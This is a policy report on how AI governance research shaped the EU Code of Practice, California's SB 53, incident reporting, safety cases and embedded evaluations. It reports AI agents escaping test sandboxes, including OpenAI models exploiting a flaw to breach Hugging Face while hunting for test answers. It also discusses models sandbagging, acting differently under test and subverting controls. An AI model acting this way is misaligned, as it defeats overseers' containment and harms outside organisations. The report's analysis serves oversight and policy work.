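In September 2024, they invited 379 people, of whom 268 were members of the OECD's expert network and 111 were other AI researchers. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. (The paper also reports that 55 did not finish, which would make 171 participants, not 166.) About a quarter of respondents worked in academia, and slightly fewer worked in each of government, business and civil society.

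Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54) and that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). They firmly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43), even temporarily (−1.03), and disagreed less strongly with leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). The Seoul commitments fall short of these preferences because each company sets its own thresholds, with outside "input", and no authority enforces them.

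Respondents were much less enthusiastic about making thresholds quantitative, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed with doing so. Respondents from the private sector were also less supportive than others of several proposals, including GovAI's idea of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
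| A company that exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The amount of computation used in training should help identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with widely available weights should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |

These differences are statistically significant, but the groups may have been very small. In the paper's comparisons of this kind, all the private-sector averages are multiples of 1/12 and all the others are multiples of 1/33. This suggests that Schuett and colleagues compared about 12 people with 33.

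The survey also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and its write-up acknowledges that the survey may have implied they are. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants, some of whom doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities. Eleven recommended GovAI's paper on risk thresholds, more than any other source. GovAI had clearly influenced how people discussed thresholds, but governments still did not have the shared thresholds they wanted. According to the survey's August 2025 write-up, it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

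### Reporting to the OECD

The Paris summit produced a way for companies to report on their risk management. The OECD designed it at the request of the G7, whose members had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

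The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026. It received another 31 reports between June and September, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count the organisations that claim a practice and see what each means by it.

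Of the six leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index that are based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

The questionnaire's topics overlap with those of GovAI and SaferAI, but also with those of almost any risk-management standard. Choi worked on both the thresholds survey and the analysis of the reports, which shows that the OECD's staff knew GovAI's researchers, but not that those researchers influenced the questions.

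### The report before the India summit

The researchers' part in the *International AI Safety Report* is much easier to establish. An early version appeared at the Seoul summit, and the 2026 edition came out in February, the same month as the summit in India. Besides the chapter lead from SaferAI and the writer from GovAI, the 2026 edition credits Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Jessica Newman, who co-wrote Berkeley's profile.

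This is the best kind of evidence, but it concerns a report that summarises research and commits no government or company to anything. Through the report, though, the researchers' complaint about missing numerical limits did reach the governments that had nominated its advisers.

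## Did they shape the law in Europe and the United States?

The summit commitments were voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) have since turned parts of them into legal duties. The researchers had a much larger part in the European rules, because two of them helped lead the drafting. In California they contributed mainly after the law had passed, by advising the state on how to carry it out.

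### Who drafted the European Code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The *Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

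The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, which took nine months. Three groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

| Group's subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

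Ziosi was then at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Anderljung was at GovAI. This is direct evidence of a kind missing for the Seoul commitments, but it does not show who proposed which clause. The chairs and vice-chairs revised the text over several rounds in response to developers, civil society and other experts, and they describe "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

### From a scenario to a decision

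Suppose a developer thinks its next model might help criminals attack hospitals. Under the Code, the developer first writes a scenario, such as a gang using the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. It builds a risk model from that scenario and tests the AI model, including with open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm and applies the acceptance criteria in its safety framework. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

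SaferAI's framework, published five months before the Code, has much the same steps. That is weak evidence of influence, since both follow standard risk management and the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity. The Code also goes beyond what companies had promised, which is stronger evidence. It requires open-ended searching for risks and estimates of their probability, and SaferAI found little of either in the companies' policies. The drafters could hardly have copied these requirements from those policies, as officials may have done with the promises made in Seoul.

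But the estimate can be very loose. The *Code of Practice* allows a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate". The developer in the example could describe the hospital attack as unlikely but severe, and the regulator would not know whether "unlikely" meant one chance in 20 per year or one in 2,000.

The acceptance criteria are similarly flexible. For most risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The developer must then justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

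Like the Code, GovAI's 2024 proposal, which Koessler and Anderljung co-wrote, relies on capability thresholds. But the proposal called for setting a risk threshold first, which the Code does not require. The Code differs more from SaferAI's method, because it requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, not a calculation of how well they must work. The *Risk Tiers* memo, published a month before the Code, also uses the word "tiers" but recommends numerical estimates of harm over capability thresholds.

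Developers must also leave a safety margin, in case tests fail to reveal a model's full abilities or users get around its safeguards. Berkeley's researchers and Anthropic's first policy had both recommended such margins since 2023, so the origin of this clause is hard to identify.

Later research can change what the Code requires without a new draft, because developers that sign it must use risk-modelling methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, came to regard SaferAI's quantitative models as the state of the art, signatories would have to use methods at least as good. However, SaferAI says the totals from its models are not ready to guide decisions.

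### The three lines of defence return

The Code most clearly matches GovAI's work in its rules on who is responsible for risk, which resemble the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended in 2022.

| Role in the Code | Who can fill it | Counterpart in Schuett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An executive such as the head of research, with managers responsible for particular projects | First line: research leads and an executive such as the chief scientific officer |
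| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Second line: a team led by a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, supported by internal audit | Third line: internal audit |
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body | The board, which receives the auditors' findings |

The model is much older than Schuett's paper, so the drafters could have taken it from banking. But they are unlikely to have taken it from AI companies, few of which had committed to internal audit. A GovAI researcher also helped lead the group responsible for governance. GovAI therefore probably influenced this clause, although the Code does not record who proposed it.

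The clause is less strict than the table suggests. A company can presume that it complies if it adopts the full arrangement, but it may divide the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure. The Code's general rule mentions internal auditors only "if available".

The Code is firmer about outside evaluators. No company in SaferAI's study had promised to protect their freedom to report their findings. A company that follows the Code must give some independent evaluators free access to its released models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

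### What changed between drafts

The list of risks that every developer had to assess shrank during drafting. Early versions included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made assessing this risk optional and kept four required risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Civil-society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act.

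In the final text, a developer must still look for other systemic risks but may judge some of them by criteria other than tiers. The text is closer to GovAI's and SaferAI's focus on catastrophes than to Berkeley's wider list.

Some developers thought the Code was still too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

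The chairs and vice-chairs had assumed when writing the chapter that it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, review the Code about every two years, and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

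### Standards committees and a contract

Researchers can also influence the European rules through formal technical standards, which the EU expects to eventually take over part of the Code's role. According to the OECD's profile *Siméon Campos*, SaferAI's founder is a technical expert at ISO/IEC, which writes international standards, and at CEN-CENELEC, which writes European ones. He can argue for SaferAI's methods there, but his position is weak evidence that a standard has adopted them, because the committees work by consensus and companies also take part.

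The AI Office has also hired some of the researchers. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into several lots. The research nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on CBRN weapons, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling.

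Over three years, the consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. It will also develop tests and try to get AI models to give dangerous help. The thresholds could matter more than anything the researchers contributed to the Code, because the Code lets each developer propose its own tiers and the AI Office needs some basis for deciding whether those tiers are too lax. However, the contract does not oblige the AI Office to adopt the thresholds or developers to follow them.

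The contract also affects the researchers' independence. SaferAI now helps a regulator assess companies that SaferAI itself grades publicly. GovAI named no government among its donors in 2025, but it now does paid work on a Commission contract. Even so, GovAI criticised the EU's rules in September 2026.

The AI Office also seeks researchers' advice through workshops. In June 2026 it invited experts to help define how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), applicants could qualify with experience testing models or a record of "thought leadership", such as prominent white papers. This rule suits think tanks, which publish many such papers.

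### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from developers, investigate them and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. It first used these powers that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

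By then AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

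In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The cases will test how far the Act reaches. Some lawyers doubt that it applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The *Code of Practice* supports a broad reading, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over the stage at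 which developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faces criticism for enforcing the Act slowly and with too few resources. The chairs had warned about staffing when they published the Code.

### What California requires

California's law followed a failed attempt at a stricter one. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, as Lawfare describes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations. None of the group's three leaders came from GovAI, SaferAI or CLTC. The main principle of the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was "trust but verify".

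Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then expanded SB 53 and said the new provisions drew on the group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) likewise described the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations. These statements are good evidence that the expert group shaped the law. It is much harder to show that the three organisations influenced SB 53, because the experts could have taken the ideas of capability thresholds and safety frameworks from the companies' own policies.

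The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's line, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer:

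- takes account of national and international standards
- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and checks whether a model has reached them
- chooses safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- responds to serious incidents
- makes sure that its staff carry out the framework
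- manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.

Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law protects whistleblowers too.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks, it does not specify an acceptable probability for such an event. A developer could set a very high threshold and still comply by explaining clearly how it chose it.

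California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks a promise in its own framework. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. But a larger problem than the size of California's fine may be that it discourages firm promises. Because the state enforces whatever a company promises, a lawyer might advise the company to write "we may" instead of "we will".

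A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law does not require developers to make such a commitment.

California legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the bill's definitions, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

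### New York, Illinois and Carnegie's advice

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, using published safety frameworks and incident reports. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that this is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a related argument in the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, writing that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to give governments the evidence they need. Companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and the state checks what they say about it.

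The details of implementation therefore matter. California has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. The state would learn almost nothing from a framework that says only that the developer "uses outside evaluators where appropriate". Asking for the evaluators' names, the access they had and the questions they studied would let it compare the developer with others.

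The report's writers include Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams of GovAI and Nada Madkour of Berkeley, who also co-wrote Berkeley's paper on intolerable risks. They say California still needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could fully automate AI research. The report appeared more than a year after the legislature passed SB 53, so it could affect only how the state applies the law or what comes next.

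### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in an environment without internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

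California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", a term that New York and Illinois define identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

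Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all these conditions. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably fell outside the exception for tests. The hardest condition to meet was the higher risk of catastrophe, because the financial damage was small. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's officials concluded that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

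The definition's basic flaw is that a developer has to report only if its model has already deceived it or become much more dangerous, but officials need the report to find out whether either has happened. The duty depends on what the developer finds, so a company that investigates less will also have less to report.

The European rules did better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach. Signatories to the Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one is injured. The report must include the chain of events, the causes and any safeguards that failed. But the developer investigates itself, and the AI Office does not have to share the lessons with other developers.

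### GovAI's proposed repairs

Zaheed Kara proposed seven changes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September 2026:

1. Developers should have to report near misses.
2. The rules should cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. It should be easier to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
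5. The rules should specify which data developers must keep.
6. Governments should try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.
7. Developers should have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone should check that they do and share the lessons with the industry.

The first two would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California. Independent investigation and shared lessons would address the gaps in the European rules. The fourth and fifth matter because Hugging Face detected an attack by an AI agent days before OpenAI revealed whose agents were responsible, and investigators cannot reconstruct such an attack if the developer has deleted its logs.

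Legal protection is the most debatable proposal. A developer that fears a fine has a reason to describe an incident as vaguely as it can. Aviation authorities have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. But if the protection is too broad, a careless developer could avoid punishment by reporting quickly. GovAI suggests a limited trial, which is a sensible way to test the proposal.

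Others had similar ideas before GovAI published its brief. Arnold and Llerena had already called for reports on unreleased models and for officials to have investigative powers. On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal was narrower than GovAI's and focused on models that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

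On the day GovAI's brief came out, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, so the brief is very unlikely to have prompted the order. The brief could have influenced the recommendations that followed in November, but the breach had already given the state a strong reason to act.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

GovAI's and SaferAI's researchers both wanted regulators eventually to set the limit on risk. Neither the EU nor California has done so.

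| What researchers asked for | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated limit on the probability and severity of harm | Developers must estimate both, but words are enough | The law defines a catastrophe but sets no probability |
| A limit set by a regulator | Developers set their own criteria and justify them to the AI Office | Developers set their own thresholds and publish them |
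| A halt if the risk is too high | Developers may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | No general requirement |
| Independent internal audit | One accepted way to meet the rules on responsibility | Developers must describe their internal governance |

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office its safety framework and its report on each model, normally without redactions. If the developer argues, for example, that its model adds little risk because competitors have released similar ones, but supports that claim poorly, the office can ask questions and eventually investigate. California mainly requires a company to explain its reasoning and keep its own promises.

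The AI Office is also well placed to deal with a problem that SaferAI's researchers raised, which is that risks add up across developers. Because it receives reports from many companies, it could in principle work out whether their combined risk is too high. But the Code accepts words instead of numbers, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because the Office cannot add five ratings of "moderate".

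The developers' and GovAI's doubts about numerical limits also apply to laws, where a number could soon be out of date. These doubts are a better argument against setting a fixed probability in law than against involving a regulator. For instance, a regulator could require particular safeguards for models above a certain capability without knowing the exact probability of harm.

California may begin setting baseline safety standards for AI itself instead of leaving them to the companies. The state published recommendations for this on 18 November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, independent testers would check models during training, development and use. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

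This is much closer to what the researchers wanted, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The four outside experts who advised on the recommendations were not from GovAI, SaferAI or CLTC, and SB 1047 had already included outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024. The California agency that wrote the report also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which had hired Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report. The researchers could have influenced the report through this connection, but it doesn't show that they did.

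The recommendations are not law. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that in mid-November California still had no standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that its new laws on AI auditors did not require developers to hire an auditor. New California laws usually take effect the following January, and the US Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

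## What have AI companies adopted in practice?

The laws in Europe and California leave companies to design most of their own risk management. In September 2026 several developers said they would adopt practices that older industries have used for decades. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, company leaders promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies agreed to hire auditors. Researchers had long recommended versions of all three. But the promises came within eleven weeks of the Hugging Face breach becoming public, so the breach may have influenced the companies more than the research did.

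### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer makes the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer looks for faults in it. This suits new technologies, because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which safeguards to require.

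In an invented example, an AI company wants to sell access to a model and claims the model won't help amateurs sabotage a town's water supply. The company argues that an amateur would have to get into the water utility's network and then reprogram the controllers that run the pumps, and that the model can't help with the reprogramming. As evidence, it reports that the model failed all 40 tasks in a test of this skill.

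To establish the claim from those failures, the company also has to argue that the tasks used controllers like the ones water companies use, that its testers tried as hard as a saboteur would, and that the model wasn't failing on purpose. A reviewer can challenge any of these arguments. If all 40 tasks used a controller that utilities stopped buying 20 years ago, the safety case would fail even though the test results were accurate.

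Two papers helped bring safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues pointed to their use in six British industries. Marie Buhl and colleagues at GovAI made a similar argument, but admitted that it was largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and its researchers later wrote templates. One sets out an "inability argument" like the one about the water supply. Another covers "AI control", where the company argues that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them.

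Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Feakins and colleagues report that both companies refer to this research in doing so. Those references are better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary, but they don't show that either company has written a safety case that a safety engineer would accept.

### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York on safety assurance, the field that safety cases come from. They think AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until they retire the system. The AI papers mostly describe a document that a company writes once its model exists, to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use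 because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is only one step.

They found other departures too. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety cases into hard standards, although safety cases are largely meant to avoid rigid rules. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about a company's safety culture are relevant only to less capable models. The York researchers suggest these arguments matter more for more capable models, since a company that cannot fully understand a dangerous model depends more on the people running it.

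Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts safety cases for a different reason. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They agree that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

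A safety case gives outsiders a written argument to attack, which would be useful even if no aircraft maker had ever produced one. The claim that the reason for using safety cases disappears if AI researchers carry over none of the older techniques therefore goes too far. A developer that drops those techniques only loses the ability to cite aviation's record as evidence that its own safety cases work.

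The complaint about timing is much stronger, and the Hugging Face breach supported it within months. The breach involved an unreleased model, so a document written to justify the model's release would have come too late.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the safety case to an earlier stage. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.) OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

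*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), a Chinese news report by 卜, describes guidelines for training, containment and monitoring. Staff should look for flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should keep the model in a secured environment, continually attack that environment to find its weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what the model does. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered past a time limit, training stops automatically.

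Before a run, someone other than the case's author looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and sets out both in a "dissent report". The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any of whom can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they must begin a plan for pausing every affected run.

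Much of this would please the researchers who graded OpenAI's earlier policies. The automatic pause leaves less to executives' discretion than a promise that the company "may" stop. The dissent report functions as a second line of defence. It also resembles a proposal in Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper that reviewers read a "risk case" against a system alongside the safety case for it. Feakins and colleagues criticised that proposal because Britain's Ministry of Defence and others had considered and rejected risk cases.

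The veto's weakness is that everyone who holds it is an executive, and at least one of them runs research. But since each can act alone, a single cautious leader can stop a run. That is an improvement on the 2023 framework, which made the chief executive the default decision-maker. The guidelines also call for board-level bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to see the cases, and for auditors to have enough access to check them. As 卜 describes them, the guidelines set no limit on acceptable risk, so a leader who reads two conflicting risk estimates has no agreed figure to compare them with.

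The guidelines partly answer the York critique, since they apply before release and staff must revisit a case when circumstances change. But a safety case that begins with reinforcement learning comes after the company has chosen the model's basic design. Feakins and colleagues wanted managers to consider a design's risks before anyone builds it, and gave the example of one that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former OpenAI safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that it was getting harder to monitor what frontier models are thinking, and asked the company not to adopt anything that made monitoring harder.

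One of the three, Jasmine Wang, is the clearest link between the research and the guidelines. She led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, moved to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme. Someone bringing a method from a research institute into a company is stronger evidence of influence than any citation, but that influence is fragile because it depends on the person staying. OpenAI dismissed Wang and her two co-authors in October 2026, within weeks of publishing the guidelines. Korbak and colleagues say they acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have made coworkers afraid to raise concerns.

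OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice and writing a framework to formalise them. The documented adoption so far is a set of instructions for writing safety cases. Outsiders would learn more from a finished case, in which they could look for the equivalent of the 40 outdated controllers.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that such tests reveal little about a company's internal controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that staff are using, and that a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the testers.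 Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

An embedded assessment is a review by outside evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pledges as part of a wider call by company leaders to slow frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

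GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* followed on 21 September. Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, including Anderljung, Williams, Kara and Casper, wrote it in response to the pledges, so it cannot have caused them. It could still affect what the companies did next, because employee-like access can mean many things. The paper discusses seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation.

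GovAI recommends that developers start these assessments immediately and cover at least three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do and how secure the controls on them are, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. It says the assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious findings. GovAI also argues that evaluators can be given the same access more securely if they work inside the company than if they work elsewhere. This bears on a concern in Gomez and colleagues' paper on internal audit, that the most useful evidence is also the most dangerous to share.

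On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce. Two of them published some of their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot's arrangements touch on all seven of GovAI's questions.

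| Design question | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| Scope | Apollo Research investigates whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce reviews how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Information gathering | Evaluators work on site in a secure environment and can hold discussions with employees |
| Duration | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
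| Timing | Apollo Research covers training, testing and internal use |
| Terms of engagement | Rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Disclosure | Public findings, with periods for responsible disclosure |
| Escalation | A procedure for oversight and resolving disputes |

The match doesn't show that OpenAI followed the paper, since any contract with outside reviewers would have to cover most of these topics. The clearest difference is in duration. A six-week review ends before GovAI's first quarterly report would be due, and a four-month review leaves time for only one. Reviews this short can show what an evaluator finds at the time, but not whether the company behaves the same way afterward.

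In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but had not mentioned the stronger pledge of 12 September.

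Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 5 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement partly because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Without that right, a narrow assessment could have led to a reassuring report, with readers assuming the assessment was broad.

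In October, Korbak and the two other dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors a narrower scope. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which is one of the four evaluators.

Nuclear power and banking have used embedded inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and American bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. Like embedded evaluators, they see staff's ordinary work as well as what the company prepares for a visit. But a nuclear plant's operator can't choose its inspectors, restrict them to one part of the plant or decide when they leave, and they work for a regulator that can shut the plant down. OpenAI chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. If they find something alarming and OpenAI disagrees, their main power is to publish,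 within limits OpenAI has agreed to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

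| Commitment | Deadline | Nearest counterpart in the internal audit papers |
|---|---|---|
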